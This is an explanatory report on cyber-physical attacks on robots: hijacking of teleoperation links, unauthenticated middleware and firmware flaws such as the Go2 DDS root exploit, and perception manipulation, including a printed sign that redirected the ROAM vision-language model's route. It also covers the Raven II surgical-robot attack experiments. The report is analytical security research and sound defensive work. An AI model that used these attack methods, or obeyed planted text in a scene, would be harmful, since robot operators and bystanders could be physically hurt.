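# Attacks on robots through remote control, firmware and sensing, and how their harms compare

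## How a robot turns signals into motion

An attack on a robot is deliberate interference with its commands, software or sensors by someone not authorised to control it. Some attacks yield data, such as video from the robot's cameras, and differ little from a break-in on an office computer. Others cause unauthorised motion, meaning that an attacker makes the robot move or prevents it from moving or stopping. The three main ways to do this are taking over the remote control, planting code that spreads from robot to robot, and deceiving the sensors and the model that interprets their data.

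These robots include humanoids, robot dogs and robot mowers. Many are examples of embodied AI, meaning an AI system that senses the physical world and acts in it through a body. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on such systems, reserves the term for machines whose behaviour is at least partly learned. This distinction matters less for security than it might seem, because a robot dog can switch between following a person's remote control and following a neural network's output while using the same motors and most of the same software.

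### From the tablet to the leg

Spot, a robot dog made by the US company Boston Dynamics, inspects mines, construction sites and energy facilities. Its operator steers it with joysticks on an Android tablet, and a STOP button in the app cuts power to the motors, according to the *Spot User Guide*. The tablet connects to Spot over Wi-Fi. This is an example of teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance over a radio link or the internet.

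On a typical robot dog, the joystick's position sets a velocity for the whole body, forward and sideways in metres per second, plus a rate of turn. The robot's own computer then moves the legs and keeps the robot balanced. Because this happens on board, a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds on the link is acceptable for ordinary driving, Sabouri (2026) estimates in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*.

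For Spot to accept velocities from a tablet or other client, the client must authenticate itself, then synchronise its clock with the robot's, acquire a lease (the right to command the robot), maintain a software stop and enable motor power, according to *Robot Services*, a page of Boston Dynamics' documentation for programmers. Other makers require much less, and Sabouri found wide differences between them.

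The onboard computer runs many programs at once. One handles the cameras, another estimates the robot's position and tilt, and another controls walking. Software called middleware carries messages between them. It is usually ROS 2 (the second version of the Robot Operating System) running over a messaging standard called DDS. A program publishes messages under a topic, such as body velocity, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives them. Middleware can also connect programs on different computers. In *LocoPilot* (2026), a teleoperation system for a robot dog with an arm, middleware connects software on the operator's workstation with software on the robot. To let a neural network drive instead of a person, the developers replace three programs on the workstation with one and leave the robot's software unchanged.

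This interchangeability creates a security risk. Unless authentication is on, a program that subscribes to velocity commands will act on any well-formed message, whoever sent it. ROS 2 offers authentication, encryption and access control, but each participant needs its own certificate and permissions file, and Sabouri reports that many research and working deployments don't use these features.

The walking controller then converts the commanded body velocity into a target angle for each joint. The Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese maker Unitree, has twelve joints in its legs. In many recent robots, the walking controller is a small neural network, called a policy, trained by trial and error in simulation. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) says these policies usually have fewer than 10 million parameters, compared with billions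 for vision and language models. The policy takes in the commanded velocity, the joint angles and speeds, and readings from an inertial measurement unit, a sensor for rotation and acceleration.

A joint controller then turns each target angle into a torque. The common rule is

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $q$ is the measured angle, $\dot{q}$ is the speed at which the joint is turning, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. The $K_p$ term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the $K_d$ term damps the movement. In *Mind the Phase* (2026), which tested learned walking on a Spot, $K_p$ was 75 and $K_d$ 1.875 at the hips. In the usual units, a motionless hip 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) short of its target would get 7.5 newton-metres. The motor electronics supply a current roughly proportional to the torque, and the leg moves.

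Sensors measure the result, and the calculation starts again. On the robot dog in *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026), the measurements go straight to the joint controller and, after filtering, to the walking policy.

### From the lens to a change of path

A robot dog that finds its own way needs another source of body velocities. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail, a system called ROAM. It took an ANYmal robot dog down a 10.1 km hiking route in the Swiss Alps and ran without human help 96.7% of the time.

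Software first shrinks images from the robot's front and rear cameras to 640 by 427 pixels, then sends them over the mobile network to a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in pictures and text and answers in text. Every 10 seconds the model returns a list of labels for what is in view, such as "gravel path", "grass" or "water". Each label has a risk score from 0 to 1 and further scores for whether the robot can step there and whether it should prefer to.

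Because the labels don't include locations, a separate segmentation network estimates the probability of each label at every pixel, six times a second. A pixel's risk is the average of the label risks, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the model has given path a risk of 0.1, grass 0.5 and lake 1.0. A pixel that is 80% likely to be path, 15% grass and 5% lake has a risk of 0.08 + 0.075 + 0.05, or about 0.2. ROAM projects these values onto a map of the surrounding 8 by 8 metres, which already holds ground heights from depth cameras and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Ten times a second, a navigation policy takes the map and the next waypoint and outputs a body velocity and a rate of turn. The robot then turns these commands into motion the same way it does the joystick's.

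In one test, the team put up a sign that warned of road work and told walkers to keep off the path. The model rated the gravel path as riskier and marked the grass as preferred, and the robot walked on the grass until another sign directed it back. The designers wanted this behaviour, but it also means that a person with a printed sign and no connection to the robot can change where it walks.

Errors travel down the same path. On the Alpine hike, the vision-language model correctly listed a fence, but the segmentation network failed to mark it properly and the robot walked into it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe this as the general pattern in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers. A misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan, then to a dangerous action. Miki and colleagues expect ROAM to fall back safely on lidar and depth cameras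 if its images become useless. That may be right for a total loss of vision, but the same sensors were presumably working when the robot walked into the fence.

### Control loops and their rates

Each stage runs in a loop at its own rate, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A slow loop sets the goal for a faster one inside it. Frey and colleagues attribute this arrangement to differences in how often sensors deliver data, how quickly a task needs an answer and how much computation it takes. A robot has to move a leg quickly to catch itself when it falls, but it can take longer to interpret a scene, which requires a large model. In *VLingNav* (2026), a Go2 sends its camera images over the internet to a server, which returns a predicted path about 2.5 times a second.

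| Loop | What it computes | Typical rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene interpretation | Labels and risks | Once every 10 seconds | Miki and colleagues |
| Path prediction by a large model | A path to follow | About 2.5 Hz | *VLingNav* |
| Local navigation | Body velocity and rate of turn | 10 Hz | Miki and colleagues |
| Walking and balance | A target angle for each joint | About 50 to 200 Hz | Frey and colleagues |
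| Joint and motor control | Torque or motor current | About 200 to 1000 Hz | Frey and colleagues |

Individual robots vary around these figures. The Go2 in *MLM* (2025) has a 10 Hz planner, a 50 Hz whole-body policy, control commands at 200 Hz and status readings at 500 Hz. In *Learning to Jump from Pixels* (2021), the innermost loop computes motor torque 40,000 times a second, so the top figure depends a good deal on whether motor electronics count as part of joint control.

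Each loop runs at its own rate, without pausing for the others. On the Go2 in *LoComposition* (2026), the policy produces new joint targets at 50 Hz, while a 500 Hz loop keeps sending the latest targets. If an attacker corrupts only an outer loop, the robot therefore still walks competently but goes to the wrong place. Corrupting an inner loop is more likely to make the robot fall, because it leaves little time for correction.

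### Where a vision-language-action model fits

In ROAM, a large model describes the scene and other programs control the movement. A vision-language-action model instead takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that developers usually make one by training an existing vision-language model further on robot demonstrations.

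Such a model could in principle command every joint directly, but on legged robots it is often too slow for that, so it sends the commands an operator would otherwise send. In *From Tabletop to Walking Bot*, Minelli, Langella and colleagues (2026) put such a model on a Go2 with an arm. The person and the model both send commands made up of the same eleven numbers: three for the body's velocity and turning, one for its pitch, six for the arm joints and one for the gripper. In both cases, a separate walking controller keeps the robot balanced.

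The model produces its commands in batches, called action chunks, with the commands in each chunk spaced at 5 Hz. Chunks of five commands made the motion jerky because each plan replaced the last before the movement had settled. With chunks of fifteen, the robot kept executing commands that no longer matched what the camera showed. The team chose ten, which is two seconds of planned motion. Between predictions, a 50 Hz program holds the body's pitch and sets its velocity to zero so that the base does not keep walking on an old command.

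A false joystick command, a false middleware message and a false model output can all arrive at the same place in the same format, but an attacker needs different means to produce each one.

### Connections to the outside, and four kinds of access

Most of these robots communicate with other devices. During set-up, the owner's phone may use Bluetooth to send the robot the name and password of the home or company Wi-Fi. Wi-Fi then carries everyday control and video. A mobile-network modem does the same job outdoors, as it did for ROAM. With many models, the owner can also use a phone app or web page that connects through the maker's cloud service. Commands and camera pictures then pass through the maker's servers, even when the owner and robot are in the same building.

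*SoK*, a survey of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), describes other uses of the cloud service. In its model, the robot runs a fast local loop of sensing, processing and action, and exchanges slower traffic with the cloud for learning, status reports and updates. The updates replace firmware, the software that the maker installs on a device to run its hardware, and anyone who can install firmware may be able to change any of the loops in the table.

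All these points at which an outsider can put something into a system or get something out of it make up its attack surface. What an attacker can do with it depends on access, which comes in four kinds:

- Touch: the attacker can reach the robot's casing, its network and USB ports or its circuit boards.
- Radio range: the attacker is close enough to exchange Bluetooth or Wi-Fi signals with the robot, or to drown them out.
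- A network connection: the attacker can send data to the robot from the same local network or, through the internet and the maker's cloud, from another continent.
- A place in the robot's surroundings: the attacker can put up a sign, shine a light or play a sound where the robot will sense it.

Sabouri's list of attacker resources is slightly different: network access, radio equipment, physical proximity and a position in the supply chain. An attacker in the supply chain still has to reach the robot, by handling a part or slipping code into an update, so the four kinds of access above cover that case. They also separate touching a robot from standing in front of it, while "proximity" covers both. One kind of access can lead to another, as when an attacker in Bluetooth range learns the Wi-Fi password.

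### What the attacks break

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain the data. Surve and colleagues describe how Pepper, a humanoid from the Japanese company SoftBank, lacked it because it sent unencrypted camera pictures and sound over Wi-Fi. Integrity means that no one can alter data or commands without authority. Feng and colleagues describe an example in which an unauthenticated program joins a robot's DDS network and publishes a false velocity, which drives the motors beyond their safe range. Availability means that data and functions are there when someone needs them. An attacker can remove it by jamming a robot dog's radio link, so that the operator's commands no longer arrive.

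In a teleoperation hijack, someone other than the authorised operator alters or issues the commands a robot obeys. The robot's software can work as designed during the attack.

A spreading firmware exploit uses a flaw in a robot's installed software to plant a worm, which is malicious code that copies itself to other robots without any action by a user. Engineers call a flaw "wormable" if it would allow this, even if no one has written such a worm.

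Perception-based manipulation changes a robot's behaviour through what it senses, without access to its software. One method is signal injection, in which an attacker uses light, sound, radio or magnetism to make a sensor produce a false measurement. The other is an adversarial input, which is a real object, image, text or sound that the sensor records correctly but the robot's model misinterprets as the attacker intends.

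Writers on remote control, firmware and sensing attacks often say that robots are vulnerable at the "physical layer", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In networking, the term covers only the transmission of raw signals. Surve and colleagues use it for a humanoid's hardware, power supply and mechanical structure, and put the sensors in a separate layer. Feng and colleagues describe a "physical interaction layer" that includes sensors, motors, power and low-level communication. From here on, this report uses "physical layer" to mean the part of a robot where computation meets radio, electronics, motors and surroundings. This definition is broader than the networking one because it has to cover the radio a hijacker may use, the sensors that receive false signals, and the motors through which any of these attacks does harm.

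## How a robot's attack surface differs from that of a software system

Writers on robot security often claim that a robot's attack surface differs in kind from a software system's, so that the methods used to protect an office network won't be enough. The claim usually rests on some mix of five premises:

- A robot's sensors accept input from anyone nearby and can't check who sent it.
- Data that arrives late can be as dangerous as data that is false.
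- Shutting down isn't always safe, because a legged robot falls.
- Programs inside a robot often trust each other without checks.
- Robots are slow to get patches, meaning software updates that fix security flaws.

How much a robot's attack surface differs from that of a software system depends partly on which system it is compared with. A robot differs more from a mail server than from the computers that run a chemical plant, which also control physical equipment and can hurt people.

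### Sensors that accept input from anyone

A program that receives a message over a network can require a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but no similar check exists for the light that reaches a camera. Encrypting the connection between the camera and the computer doesn't help, because the false information enters through the lens, before anything is encrypted.

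Software systems also take input from strangers. A mail server accepts messages from anyone, and a chatbot that searches the web reads pages that anyone could have written. The mail server's operator can require digital signatures on important messages, but a robot's designer can't authenticate the robot's surroundings this way. The designer has to check instead whether the sensor readings are plausible, for example by testing whether the lidar agrees with the camera.

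An accurate sensor doesn't solve the problem either. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot must know what a sign is allowed to change as well as what it means. They call this semantic authority. Filtering out malicious text isn't enough, because a harmless sentence can still override the authorised user's goal, as the one on the road-work sign did when it sent ROAM onto the grass.

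In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat the environment as the attack surface and note that a manipulated scene can still work against a robot after a software update. This is probably true of most updates, but an update that stopped text in the scene from changing the robot's task would defeat a printed instruction.

As Liu and colleagues point out, a physical attack has to keep working as viewing angle, distance and lighting change while the robot moves, and researchers have tested such attacks less thoroughly in the real world than on digital images. The attacker also has to be near the robot or leave an object where the robot will encounter it. A sign affects only the robots that pass it, whereas someone on the internet can try thousands of servers in an afternoon.

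### Late data

Users don't notice if a web page loads 50 milliseconds late, but Sabouri writes that the same delay can make a robot dog fall while climbing stairs, because the robot misses the moment when a swinging leg should take its weight. The delay would not affect a wheeled robot.

Sabouri cites no experiment for the 50 ms figure, and estimates in the same survey that 50 to 200 ms is acceptable on the link to a handheld controller. The two figures are compatible only if the delays occur in different places. The robot controls its balance on board, so a joystick command that arrives 50 ms late mostly changes when it turns or stops. At 1 metre per second, it travels an extra 5 cm before responding. If the delay is between the sensors and the walking policy, a policy running at 50 Hz acts on readings two or three steps old, and a 500 Hz joint loop runs 25 times during the delay. The danger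 is therefore plausible if an attacker can slow traffic inside the robot, but much less so if the attacker can only disturb the radio link.

Sabouri's other timing figures also vary in how directly they apply to robot dogs:

| Delay or interruption | Effect, according to Sabouri | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms on stairs | Missed step and a fall | No experiment cited |
| 200 ms as a foot comes down | Missed foothold | A worked example |
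| Over 200 ms on the operator's link | Operators perform much worse | One robot-dog study and a survey of remotely controlled machines in general |
| Over 500 ms on the operator's link | Precise manipulation becomes unfeasible | The same two sources |
| Link blocked for more than a few percent of the time | Some controllers may become unstable | General control theory |

Sabouri graded the survey's sources by how directly they apply to four-legged robots. Only 15 of about 130 report tests on these robots. Another 74 are about other machines, such as cars and drones, and the rest are manufacturers' documents, security notices and similar material.

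There is better evidence that false data can topple a legged robot than that late data can. Shi and colleagues (2024), whose work Sabouri describes, used small, carefully chosen disturbances to robots' commands, sensor readings and bodies to make learned walking controllers fail, including some used on the ANYmal. Without a comparable experiment on delay, there is no good basis for calling late data as dangerous as false data, even for legged robots.

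### When stopping is the hazard

If someone breaks into a server, its owner can unplug it, which takes the service down but doesn't damage the server. Cutting power to a robot dog in mid-stride sets the torque in every joint to zero, and its legs fold. Sabouri warns that an emergency stop during a fast gait can cause an uncontrolled fall, and that stairs make this worse.

This follows from the mechanics of legged robots, so it needs less experimental support than the 50 ms figure. The severity of the fall depends on whether the robot can prepare for it. Sabouri reports that Zhang and colleagues predicted falls 395 ms ahead with 95% accuracy, and that a robot hit the ground about three times as fast in an unmitigated fall as in a controlled descent. A walking policy running at 50 Hz has about 20 control steps in 395 ms to lower the body. That is enough to be useful unless the attacker already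 controls the program that would lower it.

This problem affects machines that need power to hold up themselves or something else. Many robots don't have it. A robot mower or a wheeled delivery robot can simply stop where it is. But some robots without legs do have it. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes a window-cleaning robot whose suction motors an outsider could switch off while it was working. Because suction holds the robot on the glass, switching off the motors is itself the attack.

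### Programs that trust each other

In 2020, the security firm Alias Robotics reported that mobile robots made by MiR exposed their internal network of ROS messages on every network connection. According to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), these included poorly secured wireless connections and open wired ones. (A CVE number publicly identifies a disclosed security flaw.) The exposure matters because ROS programs without authentication act on messages from anyone.

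Unitree's Go2 had a more serious flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-27509. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes finding it with another researcher in October 2025, two days after their robot arrived. A program that runs custom routines for the owner accepted instructions from the robot's internal DDS network without checking who had sent them. Anyone able to send messages on that network could therefore run their own code as root, with unrestricted control of the computer's operating system. An attacker with root access can rewrite the other programs on the computer, so any checks between those programs offer little protection.

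The two researchers reported the flaw to Unitree, which asked them to try a newer version of the firmware. That version stopped the attack by suppressing the messages they had used, but it left the vulnerable code unchanged. The same day, they reached that code through data stored in the owner's phone app (CVE-2026-27510).

Unitree confirmed both flaws in November 2025 and released patches in February 2026. But Laflamme expects CVE-2026-27509 to remain in the EDU version, for education and research, because of "the nature and requirements of that offering". Buyers of that version presumably want to send their own code to the robot, and the flaw is hard to separate from that feature.

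Turning on ROS 2's security features would help, but they have had flaws. Sabouri describes work by Deng and colleagues (2022), who found that a program could keep its access after an administrator revoked its permission. Security checks also add a little processing to every message, which matters more when a robot sends hundreds a second.

These weaknesses are avoidable. Spot requires a client to authenticate before it can command the robot, and Sabouri reports that each Spot has its own encryption keys. Office networks also guarded their perimeter but trusted devices inside it for decades, and many still do.

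### Slow patches

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. In its first analysis, the group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of 255 robot records (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

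The gap is wide, but a record counts as fixed whether the maker took a week or three years, and whether or not any owner installed the update. Some of the gap may also exist because much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a fix, whereas a robot maker can repair a flaw without telling anyone.

Some robot makers fix reported flaws and others do not. When IOActive reported flaws to six robot makers in 2017, four replied. Two of them promised fixes that never came, and one flaw got a patch more than a year later. In 2026, the exoskeleton maker Hypershell answered a report by saying it was not pursuing "vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". Spain's cybersecurity agency lists no fix for three recent flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. Unitree, by contrast, replied to Laflamme within a day and released patches in about four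 months.

Even when a manufacturer patches a flaw promptly, customers may not install the patch. Universal Robots, whose robot arms work beside people in factories, has fixed a flaw that let an attacker on the same network run commands on the arm's controller without logging in. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* points out that the fix does nothing until each customer installs it. Some manufacturers leave even more of the security work to customers. *Robot vulnerabilities, contributing publicly, getting acknowledged and raising the awareness*, a forum post about a 2018 robotics conference, quotes an unnamed manufacturer as saying, "Our robots do not have any security, we leave that up to the user".

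### The objection that robot flaws are ordinary

The best argument against a difference in kind is that people mostly break into robots the way they break into other systems. In 2017, IOActive examined more than a dozen robots and found network services that required no login, unencrypted traffic and unsigned firmware updates. In 2026, one of the researchers from that study worked with Alias Robotics on a robot mower, a powered exoskeleton and the window cleaner, and they found 38 flaws in the same classes. An AI agent did most of the analysis with human guidance, starting with only the product's name and access to it. IOActive sells security assessments, so it has a reason to stress how little has changed, but the flaws it lists are specific.

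Two other recent flaws look similar, and neither depends on the robot having a body. The Universal Robots flaw is a command injection, in which a program passes an outsider's text to the operating system, which runs part of it as a command. Web developers have dealt with that mistake for decades. LeRobot, the AI company Hugging Face's software for training and running robots, had a flaw that let an attacker run code without logging in, according to the OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026).

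Exposed and badly protected devices are also a problem outside robotics. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports on a survey of industrial networks by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In the survey, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an attacker's first way in, up from 33% a year earlier.

The Robotic Hacking Community's figures seem to support the objection. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, an attacker could exploit 897 (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. The other 229 presumably require some existing access to the computer. But only 255 of the records are specific to robots, so the 79.1% mostly reflects drones and AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could exploit 167 of the robot records over a network with no login and no action by a user. The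 group judged that 81 of the robot records, about a third, could have serious effects on physical safety.

A count of disclosures has other limits:

- It doesn't show how many attacks have happened. The 81 safety records are the group's own estimate of what could follow.
- It gives a flaw in one laboratory's robot the same weight as a flaw in every unit a large maker has sold.
- It favours products that nobody has examined. Sabouri found no disclosed flaws for ANYmal, but no published independent audit either.
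- It depends on what the compilers include. In July 2026, VicOne, a security company that helped build the database, counted "more than 20" public incidents and disclosures over 18 months. An older catalogue, which Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, presented, has passed 1,000 records by Sabouri's account.

VicOne also sells robot security. Its page *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Robotic Hacking Community "vendor-neutral", but the group's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, credits the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory with organising the group's hacking village. The figures may still be right, but a company that stands to gain from a large number helped to produce them.

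The objection's most important limit is that disclosure databases will hold mostly ordinary software flaws however easy it is to fool a robot's senses. A CVE describes a flaw in a product, usually in particular versions of its software, and a misleading sign or a laser pointed at a lidar does not fit that format. Research papers lean toward sensing attacks. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected, 29 involve perception and sensors, while middleware and networks get little attention. Liu and colleagues caution that such counts measure what researchers study rather than how dangerous the attacks are.

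An ordinary security flaw can also have physical consequences in a robot. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands from up to 70 metres away without authentication, which IOActive sees as the point where robots differ from other connected devices. The physical danger was already clear before robots had language models. Quarta and colleagues (2017) studied the controllers of industrial robots and showed, in Sabouri's summary, that attackers could bypass or compromise the safety systems and cause physically harmful behaviour. Physical consequences distinguish a robot from a mail server, but attacks on a plant's control system can have them too. Help Net Security describes how an attacker could push a temperature or pressure setting beyond what the equipment can safely handle.

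### Sorting attacks by entry point or by cause

Whether an attack looks ordinary also depends on how researchers file it. Liu and colleagues use the "first compromised trust boundary", meaning the earliest point at which an attacker makes some of the robot's information untrustworthy. They write an attack as

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$$

where $B_0$ is that first boundary, $M$ is the method, $P$ is the path through later parts of the system and $E$ is the final effect. They recognise twelve boundaries in five layers: the supply chain, incoming information, reasoning and decisions, infrastructure, and physical execution.

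Suppose two people each make a robot dog walk into a ditch. One puts up a false sign, which the camera reads correctly. The other shines a light into the camera and spoils the picture. The effect $E$ is the same, but $B_0$ is the physical scene in the first case and the sensor in the second. The first attack calls for limits on what the robot may change in response to text in the scene, and the second for a camera system that copes with interference. The Go2 flaw belongs under middleware. Liu and colleagues reserve the class of attacks on physical execution for direct tampering with trajectories, motor commands or stopping, so none of these three belongs in it.

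The rule works well for tracing an attack to a defence, but some attacks are hard to classify. A printed pattern that makes a model misidentify an object is an adversarial input under the definitions given earlier, because the camera records it accurately, but Liu and colleagues group it with corrupted sensor signals. They also concede that classifying an attack takes judgement when a single vision-language-action model handles perception, reasoning and action together.

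*SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar principle with four broader layers: the AI model, the robot, its supporting ecosystem, and governance. It sorts 96 papers by where a risk enters, regardless of where the harm appears. A tampered software package for ROS 2 security therefore belongs to the ecosystem, even if it eventually makes a robot hit a wall.

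Ma and colleagues argue that many robot failures come from a mismatch between the language model and the cyber-physical system, the combination of computers, sensors and motors that controls the body. They say failures are usually blamed on one or the other, either a language model that an attacker can talk into bad decisions or flaws in the cyber-physical system. A mismatch can arise because words leave out force, friction and timing, so a plan that makes sense in words can still be unsafe. The same action can be harmless in one posture and harmful in another. Small errors can grow as they go round the loop from sensing to action, and a series of steps that are each safe can add up to something dangerous.

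Ma and colleagues' argument fits the ROAM sign quite well, because the camera, the model and the legs all worked and a stranger still chose the route. It doesn't fit the Go2 flaw, which was caused by a program that failed to check who was sending it instructions. They also overstate the contrast with software when they write that identical inputs to digital systems produce identical outputs. The same command to delete a folder does little harm if the folder is empty and serious harm if it holds the company's accounts. Nor do they measure how many failures belong to their new category. Their argument is useful for perception-based manipulation, but older explanations account for most hijacks and worms.

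### Which premises survive

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can enter a system. By that definition, only a robot's sensors make its attack surface different in kind from that of a software system. Self-driving cars and other machines that act on what they sense also have this entry point, but an office network has no real equivalent.

The premises about stopping and late data concern what happens after an attacker gains access. The premise about stopping holds for machines that need power to stay up, but not for a mower. The premise about late data holds in a weaker form, for delays inside a legged robot's control loops. Sabouri's 50 ms figure should be treated as an estimate until someone tests it on a staircase.

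Unchecked trust between programs and slow patching are common in robots, but they result from choices by makers and owners that are also found in factories and offices. A maker can fix both with existing methods. Authentication would have stopped the Go2 attack at the first message, but it would not have stopped the attack that used the sign beside the gravel path.

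## Taking over the link between an operator and a robot

An attacker can hijack a robot by interfering with the messages between the operator's controller and the robot, without breaking into the robot's computer. The robot then obeys commands the operator never gave, or the operator's commands with their content, order or timing changed.

A jammer can choose when to cut the link between the operator and the robot, but unlike a hijacker, can't command the robot. An eavesdropper reads the commands or watches the video without changing anything, but eavesdropping often precedes hijacking because a hijacker may need to learn what a valid message looks like. An authorised operator who deliberately drives a robot into someone is misusing it, and no check on the link will catch this because every message is genuine. A thief who controls a robot with a stolen tablet counts as a hijacker, even though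 the robot may be unable to distinguish the thief from the owner.

An attacker can hijack the link in three ways, each giving more control than the last: disrupting the order or timing of the operator's commands, changing their content, or replacing the operator. The first becomes jamming if the attacker goes from dropping a few messages, which changes how the robot moves, to dropping all of them, which cuts the robot off from the operator.

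### The Raven II experiments

The most detailed measurements of all three grades come from Raven II, a surgical robot built for research at the University of Washington. A surgeon steers its two arms from a console over a network. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) connected an attacking computer to that network and recruited 20 engineering and computer science students to operate the robot. The students moved three rubber blocks from the left side of a pegboard to the right, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons. They knew that attacks might happen, but not when or which ones.

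An attacker could disturb the timing of the messages without knowing what they meant. When the attacking computer shuffled them, Raven II skipped those that arrived out of order and its arms moved in jerks. The robot tolerated a lot of loss because the console sends about 1,000 messages a second. With 55% of them missing, it still worked but had trouble gripping, and at 90% it was almost unusable for small, precise movements.

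Delay also had a large effect. The team added it to the commands and to the feedback from the robot, and published completion times for three of the students:

| Delay added to each message | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 s | 33 s | 65 s |
| About 100 ms | 100 s | 100 s | 137 s |
| 100 to 500 ms | 361 s | 154 s | 350 s |
| 400 to 600 ms | 248 s | 620 s | 261 s |
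| 300 to 700 ms | 632 s | 745 s | 229 s |

Bonaci and colleagues write that delay made the task take five times as long on average, but their published times average 46 seconds without delay and 310 seconds across all six delay settings, which is nearly seven times as long. Neither figure is precise, because there were only three students, and student C did better with the longest delays than with some shorter ones. But even 100 ms each way at least doubled everyone's time. Sabouri's estimate that 50 to 200 ms is acceptable for driving a robot dog could still be right, since steering takes less precision than picking up a block. I would not extend it to a robot dog that is using an arm.

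An attacker has to know the message format to alter the content, and Raven II's format was public. The team changed the commanded positions and rotations, reversed the grippers and inverted the two arms. Changing the grip in a single message was enough to disrupt the task. Changes to arm position were the hardest to notice, as long as they stayed within the robot's permitted range of movement. When a change would have made the arms move too fast, the robot's safety software limited the motor current and the arms slowed down.

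Five students rated the difficulty of the task with and without altered commands. One seems not to have noticed the attack. All five finished, and they adjusted within 1 to 1.5 seconds, even with the arms fully inverted. Random combinations of changes caused more trouble, with students dropping blocks, moving the arms out of the permitted area or setting off the emergency stop. The quick adaptation is encouraging, but a surgeon can do irreversible damage in a second.

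Replacing the operator took less effort than altering the commands in transit, because the attacking computer only had to read one message and then send its own, without sitting between the console and the robot. Each message carried a sequence number so that the robot could discard old commands, and Raven II obeyed whichever stream had the higher numbers. When the attacker's stream moved ahead, the robot treated the gap as ordinary packet loss and rejected the surgeon's commands as out of date.

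An attacker with the same access could also disable the robot. A single message commanding too large a movement triggered the emergency stop, and repeatedly resending the message prevented anyone from restarting the robot.

Bonaci and colleagues classify the attacks differently, using "hijacking" only for replacing the operator and "intention modification" for both disturbing and altering commands. They also describe "intention manipulation", in which an attacker falsifies the video or touch feedback so that the surgeon's well-meant commands cause harm. They expect this to be harder to detect, and harder to carry out because the robot sends back so much data. The only form of it they tested was delaying the feedback.

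The results don't transfer directly to hospitals. According to the University of Washington, surgeons usually operate from the same room over a secure wired connection, which would make these attacks much harder. The results are more relevant to robots that people control over Wi-Fi or a mobile network.

### What encryption and authentication prevent

Raven II accepted valid messages from any source, which Bonaci and colleagues call an easily fixed oversight. Encryption hides a message's contents, while authentication lets the robot check who sent it and whether anyone has changed it. Together, they stop an outsider without the keys from altering the surgeon's commands or issuing new ones. Encryption alone is weaker, because an attacker who can't read a message may still be able to record it and send it again.

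To measure the overhead of encryption, the team ran it on a separate computer between the console and the robot. Memory use rose by about 3,000 kilobytes, with no noticeable increase in processor load. The team gave no figure for the added delay, which matters more than either for a robot whose control loop runs 1,000 times a second. They also doubted that anyone could encrypt the whole video stream fast enough, and proposed authenticating every packet as a minimum. Ordinary phones now encrypt video calls, so the doubt about video looks outdated.

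Neither measure stops an attacker from delaying messages, dropping them or flooding the network with useless data. An attacker in the middle could have produced every delay in the table above without being able to read the commands.

The Washington team was also developing "operator signatures", which identify people by the forces and torques they apply to the controls. In principle, this could reveal someone using a stolen password, or a change of operator halfway through a procedure. It wouldn't help if an attacker altered the commands after they reached the robot.

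### Commands altered inside the robot

In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues attacked Raven II at that later stage. They assumed the attacker had already broken into the hospital network and could run malicious code on the robot's control computer. The operator experiences this attack in much the same way as a hijack of the link, although it no longer is one.

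When a command reaches Raven II, the control software calculates the joint positions and then the motor torques needed to carry it out. It checks that the torques are within safe limits and sends them to an electronics board that drives the motors. The malicious code changed the torques after the check and before they reached the board, which didn't check them again. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The code activated only after the surgeon had pressed the foot pedal that releases the brakes, since the arms can't move before then. It added about 2 microseconds to a 1-millisecond control cycle, too little for anyone to notice.

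The arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and the robot then went into an emergency stop. In a few cases, the jump broke the cables that move the arms. Small changes did not move the arm unless they lasted longer than 64 milliseconds, because the joint controller corrected briefer ones on the next cycles.

Securing the link would have made no difference, because the surgeon's message arrived intact and would have passed any test of its origin. The gap between the check and the motors would have remained. Alemzadeh and colleagues also argue that encryption could take too much time in a 1-millisecond cycle, but that argument is weaker because encryption needed so little processing in the earlier study.

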